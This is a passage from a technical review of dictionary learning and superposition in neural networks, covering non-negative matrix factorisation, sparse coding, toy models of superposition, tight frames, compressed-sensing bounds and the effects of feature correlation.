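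More recognisable filters do not necessarily compress images much better. In *Natural Image Coding in V1*, Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009) point out that studies disagreed widely about how much more redundancy ICA removes than methods based on covariances. Some found that the remaining dependence in natural images was insignificant, while others reported that ICA gave an extra gain of more than 100%.

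### Non-negative matrix factorisation

NMF requires every entry of X, Z and D to be positive or zero, which suits data such as word counts, pixel brightness and chemical spectra. It does not assume independence. Fu and colleagues report that chemists and remote-sensing researchers were using NMF in the 1990s to identify substances from mixed spectra. It became widely known after Lee and Seung applied it to images of faces in 1999 and obtained a dictionary of facial parts, such as noses, eyes and ears.

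The usual objective is to minimise the squared error ‖X − ZD‖² without allowing negative entries. Lee and Seung (2001), in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, analysed a method that alternates between two updates:

Z_ik ← Z_ik × (XDᵀ)_ik / (ZDDᵀ)_ik

D_kj ← D_kj × (ZᵀX)_kj / (ZᵀZD)_kj

In the first update, the numerator measures how well direction k matches data point i, and the denominator measures how well that direction matches the current reconstruction of the point. If the reconstruction contains too little of the direction, the ratio is above 1 and the coefficient grows, and if it contains too much, the coefficient shrinks. The second update does the same for the entries of the dictionary. The ratios are never negative, so the updates keep every entry non-negative. An entry that reaches exactly zero stays there, so the starting values should be positive.

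These updates are a form of gradient descent with a separate step size for each entry. The steps are not small, but Lee and Seung proved that the error never increases. They also gave similar updates for a second objective, a generalised form of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between X and ZD. Neither method is certain to find the best factorisation, because both objectives are convex in Z alone and in D alone but not in the two together. Different starting values can therefore lead to different dictionaries.

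Non-negativity tends to produce parts because it rules out cancellation. Suppose X contains the word counts of newspaper articles. PCA can use a direction that combines football words with "Christmas", because another direction can subtract "Christmas" from the articles that don't mention it. In NMF, nothing can subtract the word, so this direction is useful only for football articles that mention Christmas. A direction that contains only football words fits more articles. The dictionary therefore tends to contain many zeros, and so do the coefficients, because an article about bankruptcy law can't use a football direction and then cancel it with another. Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment on faces with 13,232 photographs and a dictionary of 49 directions, and also obtained parts of faces.

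### When a non-negative factorisation is not unique

Non-negativity does not always determine the dictionary. Suppose one article contains the word "goal" twice and "referee" once, and another contains "goal" once and "referee" twice. The data points are (2, 1) and (1, 2). At least three dictionaries reconstruct them exactly:

- (1, 0) and (0, 1), with one direction for each word
- (2, 1) and (1, 2), with one direction for each article
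- (3, 1) and (1, 3), which lie between these two choices

There are infinitely many other solutions. Adding two articles, one containing only "goal" and the other only "referee", would leave the first dictionary as the only solution, because a direction that contains both words can't help build an article that contains just one.

The additional articles make the coefficients separable, which means that each direction has at least one data point that uses it alone. *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025) traces this condition to remote sensing, where it is called the pure-pixel assumption. If an aerial image shows grass, water and concrete, some pixel must show only grass, another only water and another only concrete. The early proofs of uniqueness needed separability or something close to it. *Partial Identifiability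 for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022) describes separability of both Z and D as a strong requirement that most datasets don't meet.

*Low-Rank Matrix Factorizations with Volume-based Constraints and Regularizations* (2024) gives a weaker condition. The rows of Z are sufficiently scattered if adding them together in non-negative amounts can produce every non-negative vector z that satisfies

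z₁ + … + z_K ≥ √(K − 1) ‖z‖

and if no rotated or reflected copy of the region of non-negative vectors also contains all the rows. (Copies that merely reorder the coordinates don't count.) The vectors that satisfy the inequality form a round cone that just touches each side of the non-negative region. If the rows of Z and the columns of D are both sufficiently scattered, and K equals the rank of X, the exact factorisation is unique up to the order and scale of the directions.

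This condition is the same as separability when there are two directions, but easier to satisfy than separability when there are three. Suppose six data points have the coefficients (3, 1, 0) in every possible order. No data point uses only one direction, but the coefficients are still sufficiently scattered. If the ratio of 3 to 1 fell to 2 to 1, they would no longer be sufficiently scattered, because a rotated copy of the non-negative region would also contain all six points.

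According to *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (2022), the coefficients typically satisfy the condition because they are sparse, but the dictionary often does not, for example in imaging and recommender systems. Some versions of NMF therefore add a sparsity penalty or select the dictionary whose directions enclose the smallest volume. In the two-article example, the smallest-volume rule would give one direction for each article, which may not be what the user wants.

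Both conditions depend on which combinations of features occur, not on how often. NMF can therefore separate "December" from "Christmas" even when they are strongly correlated, if each appears in some texts without the other and the remaining conditions hold. In noisy data, however, a few such texts add little to the squared error, so a dictionary that merges the two features may fit almost as well.

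### Sparse coding

Sparse coding allows more directions than dimensions. A dictionary of this kind is overcomplete, and it can reconstruct each data point in infinitely many ways. To choose between them, sparse coding adds a penalty to the reconstruction error:

‖X − ZD‖² + λ Σ S(Z_ik)

The sum runs over all the coefficients, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and S is a function that favours codes with few nonzero coefficients. The simplest choice is the absolute value, S(z) = |z|.

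Suppose a two-dimensional layer represents "December" along (1, 0) and "Christmas" along (0, 1), and the dictionary contains these two directions and a third, (0.71, 0.71), halfway between them. A text with both features has the hidden vector (1, 1). The absolute-value penalty is 1 + 1 = 2 if the code uses the first two directions and 1.41 if it uses only the third, so minimising it gives a code with a single direction. Minimising the sum of the squared coefficients would instead give a code that uses all three directions, with coefficients of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.71.

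Sparse coding can also separate the two rare features that the neuron in the first section stores as h = f₁ − f₂. With non-negative coefficients and the directions +1 and −1, it separates them in the same way as the nonlinear decoder described there. ICA, like PCA, can return only one direction here.

Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, learned the dictionary by alternating between two steps. The first, called inference, keeps the dictionary fixed and finds the best coefficients for each image. Each coefficient z_i changes at the rate

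dz_i/dt = b_i − Σ_j C_ij z_j − (λ/σ) S′(z_i/σ)

where b_i is the inner product of the image with direction i, C_ij is the inner product of directions i and j, and σ is a scale for the coefficients. The first term increases a coefficient whose direction matches the image. The second reduces it if the active directions already account for that part of the image, so overlapping directions compete with one another. The third pushes it towards zero. (A sparse autoencoder replaces this gradual search with a single trained layer.)

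The second step changes each direction slightly to reduce the remaining error. The change is proportional to the direction's coefficient and averaged over many images. Olshausen and Field also adjusted the lengths of the directions during training to keep the variances of the coefficients equal. Without some limit on length, the method could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by making the directions longer and the coefficients smaller.

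They first tested the method on artificial images built from sparse components. It recovered the components in all three tests, including one where they overlapped. They then trained a dictionary of 192 directions on 16 × 16 pixel patches from ten photographs of natural scenes, using about 400,000 presentations. Most of the learned directions were edge-like patterns, each with its own location, orientation and scale. The excess kurtosis of the coefficients rose from 7.0 with random directions to 20 with the learned ones, and the squared reconstruction error was 10% of the image variance.

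This experiment used 192 directions for 256 pixels, so it is better evidence for the effect of the sparsity penalty than for the benefits of an overcomplete dictionary. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) gives more attention to overcomplete codes, which have more elements than the input has effective dimensions.

Bell and Sejnowski thought their results resembled those of Olshausen and Field because both methods produce very sparse outputs. The kurtosis figures of 10 and 20 are not directly comparable, since the two experiments used different images and computed the outputs differently. Unlike Bell and Sejnowski's method, sparse coding does not force its coefficients to be uncorrelated, which matters more for correlated features than the difference in kurtosis.

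### Uniqueness and correlation in sparse coding

If the dictionary is known and every set of 2k directions in it is linearly independent, a data point has at most one exact code with k or fewer nonzero coefficients. If it had two, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2k directions, with coefficients not all zero, that adds up to zero. This would contradict linear independence. A layer of width m has at most m linearly independent directions, so this condition can guarantee a unique code for at most m/2 active features at a time.

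Training may still fail to find the right dictionary. The objective is not convex in Z and D together, and even its global minimum can be wrong if features are correlated. Olshausen and Field note that the penalty can be read as assuming that the coefficients are independent, each with a distribution that peaks at zero. Sparse coding enforces independence less strictly than ICA, but its penalty still ignores which features tend to occur together.

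Sparse coding can learn the wrong dictionary when features often occur together, as "December" and "Christmas" do. Suppose the dictionary has only two directions, each of length 1. A fraction p of texts mention both words, a fraction q mention only "December", and another fraction q mention only "Christmas". If each feature has its own direction, the average absolute-value penalty is 2p + 2q. If the directions are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), it is 1.41p + 2.83q. Both dictionaries reconstruct every text exactly, so sparse coding selects the one with the lower penalty. When p is more than 1.41 times q, it selects the sum and difference of the features, which are also the directions PCA gives.

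Requiring non-negative coefficients rules out this dictionary, because a text that mentions only "Christmas" would need a negative coefficient on the difference direction. But if the dictionary has room for a third direction, including the sum alongside the two original directions still lowers the penalty for every text that mentions both words, even if their combination is not itself a feature.

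## How a layer stores more sparse features than it has dimensions

Sparse features can share dimensions even when they are independent. The smallest example is the neuron from the first section that stores two yes-or-no features as h = f₁ − f₂. With a ReLU decoder, each feature's score approaches 1 as the activation density p falls, but with the best linear decoder it stays at ½.

The neuron could instead store one feature exactly and drop the other. Shi and colleagues compare the total squared error of the two options. The shared neuron is wrong only when both features are active, which happens with probability p², and it then gets both wrong, so its total error is 2p². A neuron that stores only f₁, with a decoder that always returns 0 for f₂, has an error of p, so sharing is better when p is below ½. If the decoder returns the average of f₂ instead of 0, the error falls to p(1 − p), and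 sharing is better only when p is below ⅓. At p = 0.01, sharing reduces the error by a factor of about fifty.

### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to see whether gradient descent finds codes like this one. The inputs are the values of d independent features. Each value is 0 with probability 1 − p and otherwise uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The network compresses them into m dimensions and reconstructs them with

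f̂ = ReLU(WᵀWf + b)

Training minimises the average of Σ I_i (f_i − f̂_i)², where the importance I_i stands for how much the network's task depends on feature i. Since the decoder reuses the encoder's weights, one unit of feature j adds the inner product w_i·w_j to the readout of feature i. The bias b can set the output for a dropped feature to that feature's average, and a negative bias can remove small amounts of interference.

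One experiment used 20 features and 5 dimensions, with each feature 30% less important than the one before. Without the ReLU, the network stored the five most important features in perpendicular directions, whatever their density. With the ReLU, it did the same for dense features, but as density fell, it stored more features in overlapping directions. The less important features began to overlap first.

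Elhage and colleagues' example of five features in a plane illustrates the change. When the features are always active, the network represents the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and drops the other three. At a density of 0.2, it represents the four most important features as two pairs of opposite directions, called antipodal pairs, and drops the fifth. At 0.1, it represents all five, and their directions form a pentagon.

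### Why a ReLU makes overlap cheap

When features are sparse, most of the loss comes from inputs with a single active feature. If five independent features are each active with probability 0.05, 77% of inputs have no active feature, 20% have one and 2% have more.

Suppose only feature j is active, with value t, all feature directions have length 1, and all biases are zero. The output for feature j is then t. The output for any other feature i should be 0 but is ReLU(t w_i·w_j). If the inner product is negative, the ReLU removes the interference. If it is positive, the squared error is t²(w_i·w_j)². A linear decoder has this error for both signs, and Elhage and colleagues note that a linear network therefore never gains by storing more than m independent features.

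Training with a ReLU pushes the feature directions apart until most inner products are negative or small. Elhage and colleagues compare this to the Thomson problem of finding how electrons arrange themselves on a sphere as they repel one another.

Three directions spaced 120° apart in a plane have inner products of −½, so the decoder recovers any single active feature exactly. If two features are active with the same value t, the decoder identifies both but returns t/2 for each. If all three are active with the same value, their directions add up to zero. Shi and colleagues point out that no decoder can distinguish this input from one with no active features.

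In a pentagon, neighbouring directions have an inner product of 0.31. Trained networks reduce this interference with a slightly negative bias. The bias also lowers the output for the active feature, so the networks compensate by making the feature directions longer.

### From dropped to overlapping to dedicated

The toy model can drop a feature, store it in a direction that overlaps with others, or give it a dimension of its own. Elhage and colleagues studied the transitions between these outcomes using two features and one dimension. The first feature had importance 1, and they varied the importance I of the second from 0.1 to 10. They compared trained networks with three candidate encoders: (1, 0), which drops the second feature, (0, 1), which drops the first, and (1, −1), which stores both in opposite directions.

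The losses of these candidates are simple to work out. If the decoder returns a dropped feature's average, the squared error is the feature's variance, p/3 − p²/4. With opposite directions and zero bias, errors occur only when both features are active. The decoder then returns the difference for the larger value and 0 for the smaller, so both errors equal the smaller value. Its average square is 1/6, which gives a total loss of (1 + I)p²/6. The opposite directions have the lowest loss of the three when

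2p/(4 − 5p) < I < (4 − 5p)/(2p)

| Density p | The second feature is dropped if I is below | It has the dimension to itself if I is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.057 | 17.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 198 |

The range in which the two features share the dimension widens quickly as they become rarer. If p is 4/7 or more, sharing is never the best of the three options.

The best encoder switches abruptly from one candidate to another at these limits, where their losses cross. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change. They trained ten networks for each combination of density and importance and found similarly sharp boundaries.

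The three candidates do not cover every case. Shi and colleagues describe a calculation by Tom McGrath for a version of the network without a bias. When both features are dense and important, both weights can be close to 0.71, so the neuron stores the sum of the two features even though they are uncorrelated.

Properties other than sparsity also favour sharing dimensions. Scherlis and colleagues (2022) solved a related toy model with a quadratic objective, and Shi and colleagues review it. In this model, independent features share dimensions only if their excess kurtosis is positive. ICA uses the same quantity to find sparse sources. Sparse features often have high kurtosis, but so do features that are always active and occasionally take extreme values.

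### Fractions of a dimension

Elhage and colleagues measure how much of a dimension each feature has to itself with a quantity they call feature dimensionality:

D_i = ‖w_i‖² / Σ_j (ŵ_i·w_j)²

Here ŵ_i is w_i rescaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature whose direction is perpendicular to all the others has D_i = 1. In an antipodal pair of unit-length vectors, the sum is 1 + 1, so D_i = ½. In a triangle, it is 1 + ¼ + ¼, so D_i = ⅔. By convention, D_i is 0 for a dropped feature.

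| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Inner products | D_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | −1 | ½ |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | −0.5 | ⅔ |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | −0.33 | ¾ |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 0.31 and −0.81 | ⅖ |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted by 45°) | 8 | 3 | several values | ⅜ |

Elhage and colleagues studied networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. As they lowered the density, the values of D_i clustered at the fractions in the table instead of spreading evenly between 0 and 1. The average number of dimensions per stored feature stayed close to ½ over a wide range of densities, because the networks mostly used antipodal pairs.

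The networks built larger arrangements by placing small ones in perpendicular subspaces. For example, the Thomson problem for five points on a sphere has a solution made of a triangle and an antipodal pair perpendicular to it. Each point in the triangle has a dimensionality of ⅔ and each point in the pair has ½, whereas dividing three dimensions equally among five points would give ⅗. Features in different perpendicular subspaces don't interfere with each other, which limits how many features can disturb the readout of any one.

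The shapes become less regular when the features differ. Elhage and colleagues started from a regular pentagon of features with density 0.05 and changed the density of one. The other four directions moved away from that feature's direction when it was active more often, and closer when it was active less often. Below some density, the pentagon collapsed into two antipodal pairs and the network stopped representing the fifth feature.

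Elhage and colleagues suspected that this geometry was partly peculiar to their toy model. A later proof explains some of it more generally.

### Tight frames

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) studies the frame operator, the m × m matrix WWᵀ. Unlike the table of inner products WᵀW, it doesn't depend on the order of the features. Its eigenvectors are directions in the layer, and each eigenvalue is the sum of the squared projections of all the feature directions onto its eigenvector.

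Their example has five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane, and "heads" and "tails" form an antipodal pair on a line perpendicular to it. The eigenvalues are 3/2 for both dimensions of the plane and 2 for the line. For a feature of length 1 that lies in a single eigenspace (the space of all eigenvectors with the same eigenvalue), D_i is 1 divided by the eigenvalue, so it is ⅔ for "rock" and ½ for "heads". The five dimensionalities add up to 3, the width of the layer.

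In general they add up to at most m, and they can add up to less. Two unit directions in a plane with an inner product of 0.6 have a dimensionality of 0.74 each, or 1.47 in total, so they waste about half a dimension. Ivanov and colleagues proved that if nothing is wasted, every feature direction lies in a single eigenspace. The proof compares D_i with

ℓ_i = w_iᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹w_i

For an encoder of rank m, the ℓ_i add up to m. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives D_i ≤ ℓ_i, with equality only if w_i lies in one eigenspace. If the D_i also add up to m, then D_i = ℓ_i for every feature.

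For independent features of equal variance, ℓ_i is also the fraction of feature i's variance that the best linear decoder can recover. When a layer wastes nothing, this equals the fraction of a dimension that the feature has. Both fractions are ½ for each feature in an antipodal pair, as in the first example. Recovering more of the variance requires a nonlinear decoder.

The theorem also explains why the features form separate blocks. Different eigenspaces are perpendicular, so features in one can't interfere with features in another. Within each eigenspace, the feature vectors form a tight frame, which means their squared projections onto any line in that space add up to the same total. All the shapes in the table are tight frames. A tight frame of equal-length vectors with one more vector than dimensions must be a simplex, such as a triangle or tetrahedron. Larger frames can take more than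 one shape. For example, two perpendicular pairs of vectors in a plane form a tight frame at any angle to each other.

Ivanov and colleagues tested the theorem's assumption that features use all of a layer's dimensions in 3,200 training runs with 1,024 features, widths from 16 to 512 and densities from 1 down to 0.01. The features' dimensionalities added up to almost exactly the layer's width, m, throughout, with a slight shortfall for the sparsest features, a few of which were spread over several eigenspaces. This is good evidence that the assumption holds in toy models, but they didn't test it in other models, and the theorem doesn't explain why training leads to full use of the dimensions.

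### Compressed sensing and the choice of decoder

Compressed sensing is the study of how to recover a sparse vector from fewer linear measurements than it has entries. A layer that computes h = Wf makes m linear measurements of d feature values, so the theory applies to it directly. The theory's results depend on the number of active features k, the decoder and the kind of guarantee.

If directions may overlap slightly, the number that fit into a layer with m dimensions grows exponentially with m, for any fixed limit on their inner products. But small overlaps between pairs do not guarantee that a decoder can recover sums of features. If k features are active with values between −1 and 1, and no two directions have an inner product larger than μ in absolute value, the interference in a readout along w_i can reach kμ.

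The Welch bound limits how small μ can be. For d directions of length 1,

μ ≥ √((d − m) / (m(d − 1)))

With d = 10,000 features in m = 1,000 dimensions, some pair must have an inner product of at least 0.03. When d is much larger than m, this lower bound is close to 1/√m. If k features are active and μ is the largest inner product between any two features, keeping kμ below an error ε requires a width of about k²/ε². For this argument to work, the width must therefore grow with the square of the number of active features.

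Garg and colleagues' result in the first section implies that a different linear decoder can't avoid this growth. To recover every feature to within ε, whichever k features are active, a linear decoder needs a width of at least order (k²/log k) log(d/k), and order k² log d is enough. The lower bound holds even with the best encoder, assuming a fixed ε below ½, a very large d, and a k between 2 and some multiple of log d.

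Sparse optimisation needs much less width. The standard method, basis pursuit, finds the feature vector f with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that satisfy Wf = h. Shi and colleagues cite Candès and colleagues (2006) for the result that a width of order k log(d/k) is enough for exact recovery of every vector with k nonzero values. The encoder must approximately preserve the length of every sparse vector, a condition called restricted isometry. Suitable random encoders meet it with high probability, but a trained encoder may not. The triangle violates it for k = 3, because its three directions add up to zero.

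Basis pursuit solves an optimisation problem for each input, so it is more realistic as a method for an outside observer than as a model of the next layer. The next layer usually applies a linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity, as the toy model's decoder does. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) works out when such a decoder succeeds. It assumes that each feature is either on or off, and requires only that ReLU(WᵀWf + b) be positive for exactly the active features.

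To work for every combination of up to k active features, the bias for feature i has to meet two demands. It must be negative enough to keep the output at zero when the k other features with the largest positive overlaps are active. It must also leave the output positive when feature i is active together with the k − 1 features that reduce it most. A suitable bias exists exactly when

(sum of the k largest positive overlaps) + (sum of the k − 1 largest negative overlaps, in absolute value) < ‖w_i‖²

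for every i. Anyone who has the encoder can check this condition, whereas the corresponding conditions for basis pursuit are hard to verify.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues applied the condition (2k − 1)μ < 1 to equiangular tight frames, in which all pairs of directions have the same absolute inner product and μ is as small as the Welch bound allows. With 50 features in 25 dimensions, μ is 1/7, so the largest possible k is 3. In general, when there are many more features than dimensions, the largest k for these frames is about half the square root of the number of dimensions.

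Most combinations of active features are easier to recover than the worst one. With the same 50 features, Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an example in which the decoder correctly identifies six active features. They also proved that if each feature is active independently with the same probability, recovery succeeds with high probability when the average number of active features, k, is at most on the order of m/log d. This result requires the encoder to be close to a tight frame and its overlaps to be small compared with 1/log d.

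The improvement comes from cancellation. In the worst case, k interference terms of size 1/√m all have the same sign and add up to k/√m. In a random combination, the signs are mixed, so the terms partly cancel and their sum is typically around √(k/m). Keeping the sum small therefore requires a width m that grows with k² in the worst case but only with k in the typical case. Vompa's result for linear decoders, described in the first section, has a similar form.

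| Decoder | Sufficient width, up to constants | What it recovers | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear map | k² log d | Every value to within ε, for every combination | Values between −1 and 1, suitable encoder |
| Linear map and ReLU, every combination | k² | Which features are active | Yes-or-no features, equiangular tight frame |
| Linear map and ReLU, random combinations | k log d | Which features are active, with high probability | Independent yes-or-no features, nearly tight frame with small overlaps |
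| Sparse optimisation | k log(d/k) | Every value exactly, for every combination | Restricted isometry |

The difference between k² and k matters mainly in very wide layers. With 100,000 features in 10,000 dimensions, the smallest possible overlaps and a 1% chance of failure, Ivanitskiy and colleagues' condition for random combinations allows an average of 58 active features. An equiangular tight frame of that size would allow any combination of up to 53. With a hundred times as many features and dimensions, the figures would be about 5,700 and 527. The first figure in each pair comes from a condition that is sufficient but not necessary, so the decoder may handle more active features in practice.

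### Measuring superposition without knowing the features

Feature dimensionality and the bounds above require the encoder W, which nobody knows for a real network. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate the amount of superposition from a layer's activations instead. They first train a sparse autoencoder, a network that reconstructs the activations from a few active hidden units called latents (a later section explains how it works). They then calculate each latent's share p_i of the total activation over many inputs, and from these shares

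F = exp(−Σ p_i log p_i),  ψ = F/m

The exponent is the Shannon entropy of the shares. Bereska and colleagues call F the number of effective features. Four latents with equal shares give F = 4. If one has a share of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, F is 2.6. Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the number of neurons needed to store the features without interference, so a ψ above 1 indicates superposition.

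This interpretation doesn't follow from the geometry. Four independent features need four perpendicular directions to avoid all overlap, even if three of them are rarely active. The measure gives little weight to rare features, although a layer can store these most easily in superposition. It seems best to treat F as an index of how evenly a layer's activity is spread over latents. Bereska and colleagues recommend using it to compare networks rather than as a literal count.

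The measure worked well as an index where they could check it. They trained 100 toy models with 20 features and 5 neurons, and calculated how much superposition each had from its weights. The estimates from sparse autoencoders had a correlation of 0.94 with these values. They also tested a network trained to compute the parity of short bit strings. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, F stopped growing as they added latents. With a weak penalty it kept growing, because the autoencoder split single features among several latents.

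Two further experiments fit the theory of sparse features. Bereska and colleagues compressed transformers that reverse or sort short sequences. The reversal network used about 12 effective features in 45 dimensions. As they reduced the width, ψ rose to 1 but no higher, and performance collapsed when they reduced the width further. They suggest that these tasks use the same features on almost every input, so there is no sparsity to exploit. They also tested dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Dropout encourages a network to spread each feature over several neurons, which can make the neurons more polysemantic, but it reduced the number of effective features, F, by up to half.

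In Pythia-70M, a small language model, the measure suggests strong superposition. About 21,000 latents were active in one early layer, but the paper gives both 5,600 and 10,000 as the layer's number of effective features. Even 5,600 is about eleven times the layer's width of roughly 500.

Bereska and colleagues also used the measure to test a suggestion by Elhage and colleagues that superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has changed slightly to make a network fail. If attackers can exploit the interference between features whose directions overlap, training on adversarial examples should reduce superposition. The results for image classifiers were mixed. With two classes, adversarial training increased the number of effective features to as much as twice the original, and with ten classes it reduced the number by up to 60%. Networks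 with 8 hidden units lost features, while those with 512 gained them, even with ten classes.

Bereska and colleagues conclude that adversarial training leads networks with spare capacity to add defensive features and networks without it to remove some features. The results count against the prediction that adversarial training always reduces superposition. They are weaker evidence about whether interference causes vulnerability, because a wide layer may add features without making any of them overlap more.

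### What scaling laws suggest

Larger language models usually predict text better, and their loss falls roughly as a power of their size. Liu and colleagues (2025), whose work Shi and colleagues review, propose that superposition explains part of this pattern. If a layer stores many features in directions spread evenly over all m dimensions, the average squared inner product of two directions is 1/m, because the squared projections of a unit vector onto m perpendicular axes add up to 1. If interference causes most of the loss, the loss should fall as 1/m, so doubling the width should halve it.

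Simulations with a toy model agreed with this prediction when the network stored most of its features in overlapping directions. But when feature frequencies fell steeply, with the frequency of the i-th most common feature proportional to i^(−α), the exponent approached 2(α − 1) instead of 1.

Liu and colleagues then compared language models of different widths and estimated an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, a little below the predicted value. They treated each token (a word or part of a word) as a feature and examined its direction in the final matrix that converts hidden vectors into predictions. Token frequencies fall with an α of about 1, within the range where they expect 1/m scaling. They infer that language models operate in strong superposition.

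The agreement is suggestive, but Shi and colleagues note that it doesn't show what causes the loss to fall throughout the network. The overlap measurements cover only the final matrix, and other mechanisms could produce a similar exponent. A more direct test would be to change the width or the feature frequencies and check whether the measured interference predicts the change in loss.

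## What correlation does to the arrangement of features

Most of the theory in the previous section assumes independent features. When features are correlated, a network can keep them apart, place their directions close together, or merge them as PCA does. In the small networks of Elhage and colleagues, correlated features took perpendicular directions when there was room, but in the networks that Prieto and colleagues trained on text, related words had directions close to one another. These results differ mostly because of how much of the variance a few directions can hold and how many dimensions the layer has.

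### Correlated and anticorrelated features in small networks

Elhage and colleagues used the same ReLU autoencoder as before but grouped its input features into sets that are independent of one another. In a correlated set, all features are active together with probability p and are otherwise all zero. Their values when active are still independent, so two features in a sparse set have a correlation of only about 0.75. In an anticorrelated set, at most one feature is active at a time.

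| Features | Dimensions | Arrangement after training |
|---|---|---|
| Two correlated pairs | 2 | Partners perpendicular |
| Two anticorrelated pairs | 2 | Partners opposite |
| Three correlated pairs | 2 | Partners side by side in a hexagon |
| Two correlated sets of ten | 10 | Nearly perpendicular within each set |

The first two arrangements follow from which features are active together. Suppose a and b are one correlated pair and c and d are the other. If a is perpendicular to b, while c is opposite a and d is opposite b, errors occur only when both pairs are active. With directions of length 1 and no biases, the expected squared error is 2p²/3. If a were opposite b, the two would partly cancel every time they were active, and the error would be 2p/3, which is twenty times as large at a density of p = 0.05.

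Storing the two features of an anticorrelated pair in opposite directions causes no error, because they are never active together and the ReLU removes the negative output of the inactive one. Two dimensions can therefore hold four such features exactly, whatever their density.

Three correlated pairs are too many to separate this way in a plane, and the networks arranged the six features in a hexagon with partners next to each other. Six independent features do not form such a hexagon. When partners are adjacent, positive interference falls mostly on a feature that is active anyway, and the network can compensate by lowering that feature's bias or shortening its vector.

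In the network with two sets of ten features, almost all the overlap was between the sets. If real networks are similar, the features active on a narrow class of inputs would hardly overlap, so an observer could apply PCA to those inputs. Elhage and colleagues thought this might be useful, but not enough for claims about a network's safety, which have to hold for all inputs.

### When correlated features merge

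A network with only one dimension for two correlated features a and b can store (a + b)/√2, their first principal component, and drop the difference. The decoder then returns the average of a and b for both features. For a sparse pair like those above, this loses about 12.5% of the variance.

Elhage and colleagues studied merging with three pairs of correlated features in two dimensions. The number of pairs that merged depended on the density, and the densities at which this number changed are approximate.

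| Activation density | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.05 | No pair merged |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | One pair merged |
| 0.15 to 0.2 | Two pairs merged |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | All three pairs merged |
| Above 0.5 | Equivalent to PCA |

A likely reason is that several pairs are active at once more often when density is higher. When only one pair is active, the two numbers in the hidden vector are enough to determine both its values, provided the partners' directions differ. When two pairs are active, the same two numbers have to represent four values. At a density of 0.05, two or more pairs are active in 5% of the inputs that have any active feature. This rises to 27% at a density of 0.25 and 57% at 0.5. Merging the partners in each pair leaves only three features, which fit in the plane as a triangle.

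Elhage and colleagues concluded that PCA and superposition are complementary strategies. Stronger correlation favours PCA, greater sparsity favours superposition, and features that are both sparse and correlated often lead to a mixture of the two.

The balance can also shift during training. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with three dimensions on two correlated sets of three features. It first reached a linear solution like that of PCA and only later separated the features. The final directions formed an octahedron, with each feature opposite one from the other set. The early stage resembles what Saxe and colleagues found in linear networks, which learn the strongest correlations first.

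### When interference helps

To see how overlap can improve a readout, it helps to write the readout of the ReLU autoencoder in two parts:

f̂_i = ReLU(‖w_i‖² f_i + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i·w_j) f_j + b_i)

The first term is the signal, and the sum is the interference.

If two features always have the same value f, a layer with one dimension can store both by using w₁ = w₂ = 1/√2, so that h = √2 f. The readout of either feature is h/√2, which is exactly f. Half of this value comes from the feature itself, and the other half is interference from the other feature. The squared weight norm ‖W‖² is ½ + ½ = 1. Storing the features in perpendicular directions of length 1 would take two dimensions and a squared norm of 2, and would be no more accurate.

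The same holds for any number of equal features. If there are g of them, each weight is 1/√g and the squared norm is still 1. The signal supplies f/g of the readout, and interference supplies the rest.

Features that are correlated but not equal show what the benefit depends on. Suppose two features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, and the decoder is linear. Let s = ‖w₁‖² be the strength of the signal and c = w₁·w₂ the strength of the interference. The error for the first feature is (1 − s)f₁ − cf₂, and its variance is

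(1 − s)² + c² − 2ρc(1 − s)

The first term comes from the missing part of the signal. The second is what the interference would add if it were unrelated noise. The third is the reduction due to the interference's correlation with the missing part. In the December example, where s and c are both ½, the three terms are 0.25, 0.25 and −0.4.

Interference reduces the error only if c is positive and smaller than 2ρ(1 − s). If the feature's direction has length 1, then s = 1 and none of the feature's value is missing, so interference can only increase the error, however strong the correlation. This explains why correlated features can end up perpendicular in a network with room for directions of length 1, and close together in a network with shorter directions.

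Shi and colleagues give the general formula for the total error of this readout, again for features with mean 0:

tr((WᵀW − I) Σ (WᵀW − I))

The angles between feature directions affect the error through WᵀW, but their effect depends on the covariance matrix Σ. The same angles can therefore cause large errors on one dataset and small ones on another.

### Why weight decay and narrow layers favour shared directions

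If a network reads each feature from its own signal and uses the ReLU to remove interference, its feature directions need a length of about 1. Prieto and colleagues point out that its squared weight norm is then close to the number of features it represents, which is d if it represents them all. The PCA solution has a squared norm of only m. For 10,000 features in 200 dimensions, that is 200 rather than about 10,000.

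The norm matters if training uses weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step and has much the same effect as an L2 penalty. Suppose ten features each have variance v and pairwise correlations of 0.5. A direction with squared norm 1 captures a variance of v if it represents a single feature, but 5.5v if it is shared by all ten and lies along their first principal component. Weight decay therefore makes the shared direction a better use of the weights, even if the layer has room for ten separate ones.

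Long directions are worthwhile only if the decoder can filter the interference they cause. A result from Shi and colleagues for uncorrelated features of equal variance illustrates this. With the five directions of a pentagon at length 1, a tied linear decoder has a total squared error of 7.5 times the variance of one feature. Shrinking each direction to a squared length of 0.4 reduces their total squared length from 5 to 2 and lowers the error to 3 times that variance, the lowest any linear decoder can achieve.

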